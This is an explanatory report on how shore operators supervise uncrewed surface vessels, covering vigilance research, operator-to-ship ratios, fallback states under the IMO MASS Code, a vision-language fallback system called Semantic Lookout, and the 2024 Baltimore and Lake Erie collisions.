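Operators also have to notice problems that do not set off an alarm. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis written at MARIN, cites a 2018 experiment on ship automation by Pazouki and colleagues with 12 participants. One automated function failed without an alarm, and all but one of the participants without specific training missed the failure. The sample was tiny, but the finding is relevant because a false satellite position or a frozen picture can also occur without an alarm.

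In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, 30 minutes of passive monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance compared with 5 minutes. This is mildly reassuring, but half an hour is much shorter than a working shift, and volunteers in an experiment expect something to happen. The result is weak evidence of how well an operator would perform in the sixth hour of a night watch after months without an incident.

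Classic laboratory evidence suggests a decline within a similar period. In 1950, Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report when it skipped a step. According to Arholm, their performance fell sharply after about 30 minutes. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to supervising a boat, which is much less dull because operators also have charts, video and radio calls to attend to. However, supervising a boat as it crosses an empty bay at night may be almost as dull as watching the clock.

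Reliable software can make the problem worse. Arholm cites two laboratory studies in which people detected fewer automation failures as the automation became more reliable. If software fails once in 1,000 hours, an operator working eight-hour shifts will see a failure every 125 shifts on average. On nearly every shift, looking away has no consequences, so the habit of checking weakens. Experience may not help. In another study Arholm cites, pilots over-relied on automation more often than students did on a task unrelated to flying.

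Decision support can fail in a similar way. It helped the operators in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues. But in a simulated flight task from 1999, people with an automated aid made errors by relying on it when it failed, and did worse overall than people without one, even though they had been warned that the aid was not perfect. A good display therefore lets the operator check its advice against the chart and the video.

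Training operators to look for silent faults probably helps, and giving them something to do might too. Arholm also describes research suggesting that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands too little of it. Supervising two or three quiet vessels might therefore keep an operator more alert than supervising one, but the operator would also have more to understand when an alarm sounds.

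### Six ships at ten minutes each

The best-known proposal for supervising several vessels comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships. It makes each operator responsible for six ships. *Remote Operation Centres for Autonomous Ships* describes a version in which the operator spends about ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its progress, traffic, systems and weather, and so visits each one once an hour. The ratio was meant for open ocean with little traffic, and operators would supervise fewer ships in busier waters.

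Six ten-minute visits take the whole hour, leaving no time for breaks, paperwork, alarms or getting oriented on the next ship. If each ship also needs one two-minute intervention an hour, the total is 72 minutes, so the operator has to shorten or skip some visits. Arholm gives a different version of the plan, with five minutes of active monitoring per ship and 30 minutes spent watching all six. This is more realistic because interventions would take 12 of the 30 minutes spent watching all the ships.

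A second problem is that two ships may need help at once. Suppose calls arrive at random, each ship makes λ calls an hour on average, and each intervention lasts d hours. With n ships, the chance that at least one of the others calls during a given intervention is

P = 1 − e^(−(n−1)λd)

For six ships, one call per ship per hour and two minutes per intervention, (n − 1)λd is 5 × 1 × 1/30, or 0.167, and P is about 15%.

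| Ships per operator | Chance of another call during an intervention | Interventions interrupted in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 15% | 7.4 |

When an operator supervises six ships instead of three, the number of interventions doubles and the chance that each one is interrupted more than doubles, so the number of interrupted interventions rises nearly fivefold. A second ship that needs help during an intervention waits one minute on average for the operator to finish. In the head-on example with detection at 1,500 metres, that wait would leave only 17 of the 77 available seconds for a takeover.

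The answer depends heavily on how often ships need help and how long each intervention lasts. If each ship needed help once a day instead of once an hour, the chance of an overlap during an intervention would fall to 0.7%, and an operator supervising six ships would have about one overlap in 24 days. If each ship still needed help once an hour but interventions lasted ten minutes instead of two, the chance would rise to 57%. The calculation assumes that calls for help are independent, but a squall, a jammer or a failed network can affect several vessels in the same area at once, so real calls will tend to cluster.

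Faults that trigger no alarm would also go unseen between visits. If a ship leaves its route without an alarm just after the operator moves on, it may be 50 minutes before anyone looks closely at it again. Even at 6 knots, the ship would travel 5 nautical miles in that time.

### Sharing vessels within a team

In SINTEF's outline of the MUNIN control centre, 30 ships have five operators, or one for every six ships, supported by a relief operator, a supervisor, a captain and an engineer. That makes nine people on duty, or one for every 3.3 ships. The 30 ships also share one situation room. If each ship needed one two-minute intervention an hour, the 30 ships would need 60 minutes of intervention an hour, so one room could not handle all of it.

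When operators share ships, fewer calls have to wait. If two operators have three ships each, the responsible operator is busy with another ship for about 6% of new calls. If they share all six, both are busy for only about 1%. But each operator must then know all six ships well enough to take over quickly, and the two must agree on who is taking each call.

Lynch and colleagues note that surveillance drones commonly have a team of two each, one to fly and one to watch the video, although researchers are also investigating how one person could supervise several drones. Decisions at sea are usually less urgent than in the air because vessels are slower, but ships need to act earlier because they respond slowly. On a demanding USV mission, such as the pipe inspection near the riverbank, even one boat can be too much for one person.

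### Evidence on supervising several vessels

Arholm compared operators supervising one, three or six vessels in MARIN's first simulated control centre. The participants were thirteen men with some experience of maritime navigation. Each went through four scenarios, three of which included a planned incident. The scenario without an incident always came first, so that participants would learn to trust the automation. Those with three or six vessels reported poorer situation awareness and a higher workload than those with one.

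With only four or five people in each group, one unusually confident participant could shift the result. Self-rated awareness is also an imperfect measure, because operators do not know which vessels they have missed. Arholm concluded that this interface did not support more than one vessel, and a better one might. Still, the direction of the result matches the larger experiment by Veitch and colleagues, in which performance fell with three vessels. Christensen and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no published demonstration of one operator supervising several vessels robustly in realistic conditions.

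Companies have nevertheless begun assigning several vessels to one operator. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the Norwegian company Massterly received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and expanded to two per operator that October. In February 2026 it finished internal tests and began a trial with three. The project coordinator, Frikk Sandvik, said much of the effort went into changing procedures and building trust between "sea and shore teams". His remark suggests that people aboard still share the work, which would make the operator's job easier than with unmanned vessels.

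Reports from USV companies are less specific. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026), Carsten Haagensen, an executive at the survey company Ocean Infinity, writes about coastal surveillance in the Middle East. He says a small team on shore can oversee multiple vessels, but only if the data, procedures and decision-making are designed for it. He does not give the number of people or vessels, so each person may still be supervising only one vessel. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, also sees the industry moving from one vessel per operator to several.

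These reports do not contradict the experiments, because the companies describe whole operations, most of which are probably uneventful, while the experiments concentrate on emergencies. One person may watch three vessels without trouble for months and still respond worse to an emergency than someone watching one. Massterly's step-by-step expansion is sensible, but reaching three vessels is not in itself evidence of safety. To judge safety, a regulator would need to know how many interventions each vessel required per hour, how long they lasted, and how often a second vessel had to wait.

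## Fallback behaviour and the rules on human control

A vessel that needs help may have to wait a minute or more while its operator deals with another vessel, and a lost link can make the wait much longer. Until someone takes over, the vessel has to act by itself. It can hold position, slow down, stop its motors, continue, return, or follow a prepared escape route.

### What a vessel can do while it waits

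| Action | Where it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Sheltered water with little traffic | The boat stays in another vessel's path, or no longer knows its position |
| Slow down | Open water with the hazard some way ahead | The boat steers poorly and a current carries it |
| Stop the motors | A swimmer is close to the propeller | The boat drifts ashore |
| Continue | A clear route and a brief loss of contact | The fault is in the sensors that keep the route clear |
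| Return | A route the boat has just travelled | The current is too strong, the battery too low or the tide has fallen |
| Follow an escape route | Well-charted water | Something new is in the way |

Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping is not always possible and can increase the danger. Suppose a boat stops its motors 100 metres from a rocky shore, and wind and current together push it towards the rocks at half a metre per second. It will hit them in 200 seconds. An operator who takes over in 20 seconds can easily drive it clear, but one who needs three minutes to take over has only 20 seconds left.

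Holding position prevents that drift but can be just as dangerous in a shipping lane. Suppose a USV is halfway across a lane one nautical mile wide when it loses its link. A cargo ship two nautical miles away is approaching along the lane at 15 knots and will arrive in eight minutes. If the USV continues at 6 knots, it leaves the lane in five minutes. If it holds position, it stays in front of the ship and depends on the ship's crew to notice it.

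A boat also needs an accurate position fix to stay in place. When a jammer blocks the satellite signals, the software can only estimate how far the boat has drifted. If a spoofed position moves east at half a metre per second, the software will drive the boat west at the same speed to compensate.

Slowing down gives the operator more time but weakens the steering. The force on a rudder is roughly proportional to the square of the water's speed past it, so halving that speed cuts the force to about a quarter. A boat that slows to 1 metre per second through the water while heading into a current of 1.5 metres per second moves backwards over the ground.

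Continuing is often best when the link fails briefly. On one of the cruise ships that Zhao and colleagues studied, the satellite link dropped almost three times an hour, usually for a second or less. A boat that stopped every time would be a nuisance to other vessels. If the software waited ten seconds before reacting, it would ignore most of these interruptions, but a boat doing 10 knots would travel 51 metres in that time. A sensible delay is therefore longer offshore than beside a riverbank.

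A boat that loses its link may not have enough power to return home. The boat in the earlier battery example had three hours of power and travelled downstream at 1.5 metres per second through the water, with a current of 0.5 metres per second. If it loses its link after 90 minutes, it is 10.8 kilometres from home but can cover only 5.4 kilometres against the current before its batteries run out. A landing place further downstream would be a better destination.

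An operator can prepare such a destination before launch by checking an escape route for each part of the mission and storing it on the boat. The boat can then follow the route without a link. But nobody can know in advance whether an angler will be moored there that afternoon, so the boat still needs working obstacle detection.

The right fallback therefore depends on both where the vessel is and what has failed. A single fallback for the whole mission is simple to program and test, but on most routes it will be the wrong action in at least one place.

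### From the draft MASS Code to the adopted text

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains the MASS Code as adopted in May. Christensen and colleagues designed their fallback system around a 2024 draft, and most of the provisions they quote remain in the adopted version. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should".

| Subject | 2024 draft, as Christensen and colleagues describe it | Adopted text |
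|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | A system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its domain | Unchanged |
| Fallback | A ship that leaves its operational envelope should enter a predefined fallback state | Unchanged |
| Notification | The ship should notify its crew and the operator | The ship should be able to notify them both on entering the fallback state and while in it |
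| Override | A person should be able to override the navigation system "at all times" and take control immediately | A person should be able to override it from any place where navigation can be controlled, and take control immediately |
| Voyage plan | The system should not use or change the plan without approval, by the operator in one passage and the master in another | The master should approve the plan and any change, and verify that it is correct |

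The operational envelope describes what the ship as a whole can and cannot do, while each system has its own operational design domain. Suppose fog takes the cameras outside their domain. If radar and the other equipment still allow the ship to navigate within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may continue. If the radar then fails and the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state. If it cannot enter one, the company should activate a contingency plan.

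The Code does not prescribe what the ship does in a fallback state. This is sensible, since a rule that every ship must stop would be dangerous in the shipping lane example. Designers should instead show through a risk assessment that the chosen response avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment, and does not create an "intolerable risk". Depending on that assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback. Its records should list each fallback, what triggers it, and the order in which the ship tries them. The ship should also be able to drop its anchor automatically or on a remote command during a fallback, which gives it another option in shallow water.

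The company should monitor the connection and have measures for losing it, including a fallback state "when necessary", so a ship that loses its link may continue if it can do so safely. The rules are stricter if someone breaks into the remote operations centre. The company should be able to cut off the centre's control, and the ship should then enter a fallback state until a secure centre takes over, unless people can take control elsewhere, for instance on board.

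Removing "at all times" from the override provision matters less than it might seem, because an operator on shore cannot override a ship whose link has failed. The draft set a requirement that a remotely supervised ship could not always meet. The adopted text still requires the override to be simple to use and independent of the system it controls.

### Masters and remote operators under the Code

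Every ship under the Code should have a human master, even when software is steering and nobody is aboard. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Different people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. IMO also keeps the master's duty to help people in distress, so an uncrewed ship should have a rescue plan and rescue equipment that people can use without help from a crew.

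The operator on watch may not be the master. If an authority closes a channel at night, the operator can override the software and steer clear, but the master has to approve a changed voyage plan before the navigation system can use it. A company therefore needs a way to reach the master quickly.

Remote operators should be qualified at least to the level of STCW, the international convention on training and watchkeeping for seafarers. They also need training in remote operation and in the particular ship and control centre. National authorities may count work in a control centre as time at sea when an operator renews a certificate.

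The Code states that operators should get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand a situation before they take responsibility, but it gives no figure in seconds. Estimates of takeover time range from a few seconds to several minutes, so each national authority will have to judge what is ample, preferably from tests with the company's own operators. The Code also sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre that runs several ships needs a staffing plan approved by the authorities concerned, and adding a second ship may require a review of the original approval.

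Kei writes that developers in the wider industry pay too little attention to how people will supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them, and that training has not kept up with the technology.

IMO plans to collect evidence in a trial phase before making the Code mandatory. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO expected to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan this phase, and aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030. Under IMO's own timetable, it will check whether that version is mature enough, and the planned start date of January 2032 may change.

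### Vessels outside the Code and the British rules

Besides warships, the Code excludes high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. It also excludes passenger ferries, because it covers only cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. These are broadly cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. National rules matter more for most of the boats that Peng and colleagues studied.

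Britain's rules for such boats are in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Workboat Code Edition 3*, which came into force on 13 December 2023. Its Annex 2 covers remotely operated vessels with nobody aboard. According to the agency's *MCA position on consultation feedback*, the Code applies to British vessels anywhere and to foreign workboats operating from British ports, and regulations passed in 2023 give it legal force for vessels certified under it. The draft of Annex 2 covered checks before departure, responses to distress, navigation, remote control and safety management, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Maritime autonomous surface ships consultation for new MCA workboat regulations*.

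From 31 December 2024, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M)* allows eligible remotely operated vessels from 2.5 metres to just under 4.5 metres long to operate without a certificate from the agency. Under the amended notice, a boat capable of more than 6 knots does not qualify, and the owner declares the boat's top speed on a form. The agency can inspect any boat and stop it from operating if it poses a serious risk.

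The 4.3-metre catamaran that Klinger and colleagues tested had a top speed of 2.8 metres per second, or 5.4 knots, so it would have met both the length and speed limits, while a 30-knot patrol boat of the same length would exceed the speed limit. The speed limit makes sense because the energy of a collision rises with the square of speed, and a boat has 25 times as much energy at 30 knots as at 6.

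The British and international rules largely agree on operators' qualifications. The main difference is that Britain's rules are binding and cover small workboats. Other countries are also writing guidance, and the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) issued an instruction for its inspectors in June.

### Can a remote operator keep a proper lookout?

None of these rules settles the older question of whether the COLREGs assume people aboard. Lieutenant Meyers of the US Coast Guard argues that they do, partly because Rule 5 requires a vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times and to use every other suitable means to judge the risk of collision. The Code of Federal Regulations repeats the rule for American inland waters (*33 C.F.R. § 83.05*).

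A U.S. Naval Institute article argues that, although the text of Rule 5 does not plainly require anyone on board, mariners and courts have always understood a proper lookout to be a trained person who is physically present. An English judge, ruling on a 2007 collision between the Samco Europe and the MSC Prestige, wrote that safe navigation needs a good visual lookout as well as electronic aids. In the 1978 case of the tug Ocean Prince, an American court held that failing to post a lookout when conditions required one breached a legal duty. *Farwell's Rules of the Nautical Road*, a standard handbook, treats cameras and sound equipment as additions to a lookout, not replacements.

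These authorities support the strict reading less than they appear to, because the court cases concerned crewed ships whose people kept a poor watch or none. As the article describes them, no judge had to decide whether someone on shore watching live cameras and listening to microphones would count as a lookout. The strict reading is even harder to defend for an operator on a riverbank, who can see and hear the boat's surroundings directly without being aboard.

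The article's second argument is stronger. Rule 5 applies "at all times", and satellite links are too unreliable to guarantee that a remote lookout can always see and hear. A one-second interruption hardly matters, since a lookout on deck also looks away briefly. But if the link fails for ten minutes in traffic, no person is keeping a lookout, and the vessel complies only if its software can count as a lookout. That would be hard to argue for a small boat with one camera, because current detectors still miss many small objects.

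The opposing view is that existing rules can accommodate uncrewed vessels. In 2015 USCG Proceedings, a Coast Guard magazine, reported a consensus for continuing discussions towards that aim, but raised the question of how such vessels would meet the requirements for lookouts, lights and sound signals. The MASS Code goes further by allowing remote operators to keep a safe watch from shore and national authorities to treat the control centre as an extension of the ship's bridge. Ships under the Code must still follow the COLREGs, so IMO evidently believes that a remote watch can comply with them.

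This is probably the better reading, provided that the operator can see and hear enough. But a voluntary code cannot amend the COLREGs, which are a treaty, and a court could still disagree. A boat without microphones, supervised from a distant control room, would have trouble complying under either reading because nobody could hear its surroundings.

The Naval Institute article warns that after a collision, a court would probably treat the lack of a proper lookout as a cause unless the owner could prove otherwise, which could decide who pays. It also describes political risks. China seized an American surveillance drone in 2016 and Iran seized an unmanned Navy vessel in 2022, both citing the safety of navigation. Both countries returned what they had taken, though cameras were missing from the vessel Iran had seized.

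The article also considers how other crews should treat an uncrewed vessel. The COLREGs give priority to a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance. The ordinary delay of remote control does not qualify, but an equipment failure might. A boat drifting with a dead motor therefore has a good claim to that status. The claim is much weaker for a boat with working motors that is waiting for its operator, so a fallback should not depend on other vessels giving way.

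The article proposes new international rules requiring a microphone that can pick up ships' sound signals and an all-round camera that also works in infrared. The MASS Code instead sets the general goal that a navigation system should continuously monitor everything needed for safe navigation. Designers can therefore use better sensors later, but a court has fewer specific requirements to check a system against.

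### How Semantic Lookout chooses a fallback

A fixed list of fallbacks works poorly when the right action depends on what a hazard means. Holding position may be sensible near a keep-out sign but is a bad idea next to a burning yacht. Christensen and colleagues built Semantic Lookout to choose an action in the interval between an alert and the operator's takeover. It uses a vision-language model, but limits the model to paths that other software has already checked:

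1. After an alert, the system takes one image from a camera facing forward. A segmentation program marks which pixels are water.
2. It generates short, straight paths ahead of the boat. It rejects any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of anything else in the image.
3. It keeps up to 15 well-spaced paths, numbers them and draws them on the image. Option 0 is to hold position.
4. The model receives the marked image and an instruction to hold position if unsure. It returns a short description of the hazard, what the hazard implies, what to do and the number of its chosen option.
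5. The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. It does not choose again along the way.

If the model fails to answer, gives an invalid answer or has no safe path to choose, the boat holds position and the system notifies the operator. This default is reasonable in a sheltered harbour but would need changing for a shipping lane.

The 40-pixel margin is only a rough substitute for distance. On the 60-degree camera used in the earlier examples, 40 pixels cover 2.4 metres at 100 metres away but only 24 centimetres at 10 metres. The margin is therefore smallest close to the boat, where it matters most. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding sensors that measure range.

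### Agreement with human judgement

The team tested the system on the 40 harbour scenes described earlier. Half were photographs of real diver-down flags or people in the water. For the other half, they used an image generator to add fires or warning signs to real photographs, because staging a fire near the boat would have been dangerous.

At least 11 people judged each scene, marking every option they considered acceptable and picking the best one. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it, and up to three options could count as best when opinion was divided. The team ran each model three times per scene and used the majority choice, or defaulted to holding position if there was no majority.

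| Method | Choice was acceptable | Choice was among the best | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 43% | 6 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The best model beat the simple rules. The judges accepted its choices in 27 scenes and rejected them in 13, while always holding position was acceptable in 18. The model's choices were among the best in 19 scenes, against 15 for holding position. The best models had described the same scenes well, so they were better at recognising a hazard than at choosing a particular path around it.

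With only 40 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 52% to 80%. The true figure may also be lower because the team chose this setup as the best of about 20 tested on the same scenes. Models released since 2025 would probably do better.

The delay also matters more than the test shows, because the team assumed that the boat was at rest when the alert came. A boat doing 10 knots would travel about 83 metres in 16 seconds and could reach a diver before the model answered. It would need a quick first reaction, such as slowing down, while the model worked out what to do next.

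### Keeping away from fires

In the ten fire scenes, the team simulated how far each method would take the boat from the flames. The table gives the average change in distance, where a positive number means the boat moved away.

| Method | After 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout | −0.3 m | +1.1 m | +3.5 m |
| Keep course | −4.0 m | −4.3 m | −4.3 m |
| Keep to starboard | −2.6 m | −2.9 m | −2.9 m |
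| Hold position | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

Semantic Lookout did better than holding course or turning to starboard, both of which took the boat closer to the fire. Its advantage over holding position was small. After a minute, the boat was between 0.9 metres closer to the fire and 19.5 metres further away, and without the most successful scene the average gain was only 1.7 metres. The boat may have been slightly closer after the first ten seconds because every path began by going forward. A person would often back away from a fire, but the system could not choose to.

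The simulation started when the boat began to move, so it did not include the model's delay. It also assumed that the fire stayed in one place, whereas a burning yacht can drift and its smoke spreads downwind. The model usually avoided approaching a visible fire, but gaining a few metres would do little to protect a boat from an explosion.

### Five runs in a harbour

The team then tested the whole sequence on milliAmpere, a small research ferry, in a sheltered harbour. In each of five runs, the boat encountered a diver-down flag, the model chose a path, and an operator in a remote operations centre took over with a joystick and brought the boat safely to the dock. In the run the paper describes in detail, the model recognised the flag on a buoy to starboard and chose a path along the middle of the channel, leaving room for divers.

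The system worked as designed, but the trial was easy in several respects. The researchers raised the alert by hand, so they did not test whether the boat would notice the hazard by itself. They also used a model chosen for its good results with diver flags. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. Five successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of completing all five.

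The joystick had priority but did not give the operator full control at once. The control software combined the two commands as

τ = (1 − α)τ_m + (0.5 + 0.5α)τ_h

where τ_m is the automatic command, τ_h is the operator's command, and α rises from 0 to 1 during the takeover. Suppose the software calls for 20% forward thrust and the operator asks for 20% reverse. At first the result is 20 − 10, or 10% forward, so the boat is still pushing ahead. If the operator asks for full reverse, the result is 30% reverse, rising to 100% as α reaches 1. The gradual change makes the handover smoother and lets the software resume control if the link fails partway through. Whether it meets the MASS Code's requirement for immediate control depends on how quickly α rises, and an emergency button that sets it to 1 at once would remove the doubt.

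The operators thought aloud during the runs and answered questions afterwards. They wanted a permanent, obvious indication of whether they or the software had control. They found it hard to divide their attention between the map and the camera view, and asked for the hazard and the planned path to appear on the camera image. They preferred short messages to dense text and wanted to know when the system had last seen the hazard. These suggestions come from five sessions of one scenario, so they are useful to designers but don't prove that such a display would make takeovers safer.

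### What limits the system

Semantic Lookout uses only what is in the camera's view, so it may choose a path away from a diver without accounting for a ferry approaching from behind. The team did not test it at night or in glare, rain or spray, and all 40 scenes came from one harbour. The boat also follows a single straight path without choosing again, so it cannot respond if a swimmer moves into its way.

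The fallback also depends on the alarm. If the alarm misses a diver-down flag, the vision-language model never receives the image. The team tried a fast image-based alarm on a small sample, but left a full test of missed hazards and false alarms for later.

Christensen and colleagues argue that the system fits the MASS Code because it notifies the operator, allows an override and leaves the voyage plan unchanged. Their argument is reasonable for the voyage plan, since ships routinely make short detours to avoid collisions without changing their destination or planned route. It is less clear that the system meets another provision, under which designers should define the fallback response in advance and be able to test it. The system generates paths by fixed rules, but the model can choose differently when given the same image. A regulator could therefore test it on thousands of scenes and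 still not know what it would choose in the next one.

The models also ran as online services. If the boat loses its internet connection, it cannot send the image or receive an answer, and the system falls back on holding position. In its tested form, Semantic Lookout can therefore help when an operator is slow to respond, but not when the connection has failed. The team suggests trying smaller models that could run on the boat.

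## The record at sea, including two collisions under supervision

Some USVs stay at sea for days or months, which is good evidence that they do not need constant manual control. Published accounts of these voyages usually give the duration or distance, but seldom how often an operator stepped in.

### Long deployments

From April to November 2026, the US Coast Guard used six Saildrone Voyagers to collect weather data and observe boat traffic on the Great Lakes. Each is 33 feet (10 metres) long and carries radar, AIS and a camera. In May, the Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Great Lakes District set to use autonomous sail drones* (2026) called the boats autonomous and said they had collision-avoidance software. It added that people would monitor them around the clock and could take manual control if needed. In November, MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026)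 described the same boats as "remotely piloted 24/7" from control centres in three time zones.

Someone monitoring a boat might touch the controls once a week, while someone piloting it might do so every few minutes. Neither account gives the number of interventions or the number of boats per operator. The season therefore shows that boats of this size can work on large lakes for months under constant human watch, but not how much work the operators did.

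The British company ACUA Ocean's vessel PIONEER left Plymouth on 22 June 2026 and worked 16 to 20 nautical miles offshore until 26 June. According to MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026), the vessel spent more than 100 hours at sea "without physical intervention", in waves above 2 metres, electrical storms and temperatures over 35°C. It surveyed the seabed while a second team, near Cheltenham, operated the vessel's radio surveillance equipment.

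No "physical intervention" presumably means nobody had to board the vessel or tow it home. Operators in Plymouth monitored and controlled PIONEER throughout, and MarineLink also describes the voyage as remote-controlled. The trial is therefore good evidence that the hull, power supply and data link can survive five rough days, but little evidence of how well the software navigates by itself.

The US military has published a more useful figure for some longer passages, the share of the distance sailed in autonomous mode. In 2021 the Department of Defense reported that Nomad, a converted supply vessel, had sailed 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California through the Panama Canal, 98% of the way in autonomous mode. The other 2% is about 88 nautical miles, and the canal, which is about 44 nautical miles long, would account for half of that if people steered through it. In 2023 and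 early 2024, four Navy vessels covered 46,651 nautical miles in the Pacific over about five months, mostly in autonomous mode.

These passages show that full autonomy is possible in some conditions, at least for steering in open water. But the percentage of distance sailed autonomously is a poor guide to the operator's work. It would be the same whether an operator took over once for 88 miles or made several hundred short corrections totaling 88 miles. It also excludes orders the operator gives without leaving autonomous mode, such as moving a waypoint to avoid a ship.

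### Why distance does not measure autonomy

Suppose two boats each cover 1,000 nautical miles without damage. The first boat's operator never intervenes, while the second's intervenes 200 times, or once every 5 miles on average. Both companies can truthfully advertise a 1,000-mile voyage, although only the first boat completed it without human intervention.

A count of interventions would help if it sorted them by reason, because some do not correct the software, such as moving a waypoint when a scientist wants another sample. An operator who turns the boat away from a ferry is probably correcting the software, although the software might have turned a few seconds later. The operator would need to record what the boat was about to do, and the company could replay the encounter in simulation to see whether the software would have avoided the ferry.

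The amount of traffic also matters, so interventions per encounter are a better measure of collision avoidance than interventions per mile. A boat that meets two ships in 100 hours has had only two chances to mishandle an encounter, and a boat in a busy harbour may have that many in ten minutes.

A low rate of interventions can be misleading, because an operator who is not watching does not intervene either. Two collisions in the United States, three days apart in August 2024, illustrate this problem.

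### The Baltimore collision

On 7 August 2024, a boat undergoing a 72-hour test in Baltimore hit a rowing scull and cut it in half. The Coast Guard's investigation found that the boat's collision avoidance was switched off. The test had a crew of two instead of three, and both were distracted. The investigators also listed the rower's inadequate lookout as a cause.

With collision avoidance off, the rower's safety depended on the crew and on the rower. Adding people to a watch makes it much safer if their lapses are independent. If each person looks away 10% of the time, two people will both be looking away 1% of the time, and all three 0.1%. But people working on the same test are often distracted by the same thing, such as a fault on a screen, and then two or three may be little better than one. The missing third person would have helped most if keeping a lookout had been their only job.

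The finding about the rower is fair, because the duty to keep a lookout applies to every vessel. But a sculler faces the stern and has to turn round to see ahead. Anyone testing a boat where people row should expect rowers to miss things and not rely on them to get out of the way.

The software might not have prevented the collision even if it had been on. A scull is narrow and very low, and both radar and cameras often miss such objects. The collision is good evidence that the supervision failed, but it does not show how well the boat's collision avoidance worked.

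### The Lake Erie collision

The second collision involved a SeaTrac SP-48, a 15.7-foot (4.8-metre) boat shaped rather like a surfboard. A laboratory of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using it on Lake Erie. According to WTOL, a local television station, NOAA said researchers had positioned the boat on the evening of Saturday 10 August. They planned to guide it towards shore the next morning to take water samples and monitor harmful algal blooms.

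The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published its findings on 27 October 2026. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the boat was about six miles off Monroe, Michigan, in a form of station-keeping called "adapted hold". It returned automatically whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) from its set position, but it could not assess traffic or move out of the way.

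A pilot on shore was responsible for the boat. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) adds that he was working from home and that the boat's navigation cameras were off. Larger recreational boats regularly passed through the area.

At about 19:12, a 45-foot motorboat doing about 20 knots ran over the USV. The motorboat heeled sharply and threw its driver to the deck. He stopped the engines and called for a tow. The USV broke up under the hull and jammed in the starboard propeller unit. A towing crew brought both vessels ashore still stuck together. The driver had minor injuries. The USV, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the motorboat needed about $100,000 in repairs.

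People at the harbour did not know what the object under the motorboat was until NOAA claimed it. NOAA (2024) recorded that its incident staff heard about the collision on 12 August, two days after it happened, and that the Coast Guard was asking about the boat's lighting and collision avoidance. A clear name and telephone number on the hull would have prevented some of the confusion and delay.

An operator who considers only damage to the USV, and not to other vessels such as the motorboat, will intervene too rarely. Adding the motorboat owner's $100,000 to the loss in the earlier example lowers the collision risk that justifies a $500 interruption from about 0.3% to less than 0.2%, and counting the risk of injury lowers it further.

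### Why the driver did not see it

The driver had six decades of boating experience and had taken safety courses several times. He never saw the USV he hit, according to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026). Its hull stood about one foot above the water, and the waves were about three feet high.

A three-foot wave rises roughly 18 inches above the average water level, so a crest could completely hide the hull from someone looking at a low angle. A driver sitting higher up could only glimpse it over some of the crests. At 20 knots, a boat covers 10.3 metres every second. If the driver could have recognised the USV from 100 metres away, he would have had about ten seconds to notice it and turn, and a five-second look at his instruments would have taken half of that time.

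His radar and chart plotter were off, and he was not using AIS. None of this broke the rules for a boat of that size. The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have shown him the USV, but radar probably would not have because of its fibreglass hull. Schuler reports that the NTSB thought the radar and AIS equipment typical of recreational boats in the area was unlikely to detect the USV. The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if few of those boats have AIS receivers. A transponder is useful for warning cargo ships, but many drivers on a lake full of motorboats will not receive its signal.

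The USV had no horn either. The pilot could have tried the radio, as the operator near the Yangtze did to wake a watchkeeper, but Swanson reports that the motorboat's driver was not monitoring VHF. From the USV's side, the only reliable way to prevent the collision was to notice the motorboat early and move out of its way.

### What the pilot could have done

If the pilot needed 20 seconds to take over and the USV needed another 20 to get clear, the motorboat would cover about 410 metres in that time at 20 knots. At that distance, a boat 4 metres wide is about 16 pixels across on the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples. An attentive pilot could probably have seen it on a camera pointing the right way, although waves would sometimes have blocked the view from such a low hull. One such camera covers only a sixth of the horizon, so the pilot would have needed several, or one that turned.

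With the cameras off, attentiveness would have made little difference. The motorboat was not using AIS, so it would not have appeared on an AIS display either. The USV was holding its position, which the pilot could check.

The NTSB called the operator's monitoring passive and insufficient for an area that recreational boats used. Passive monitoring relies on the vessel to alert the operator, but this vessel could not recognise an approaching boat, so it could not have warned him of one.

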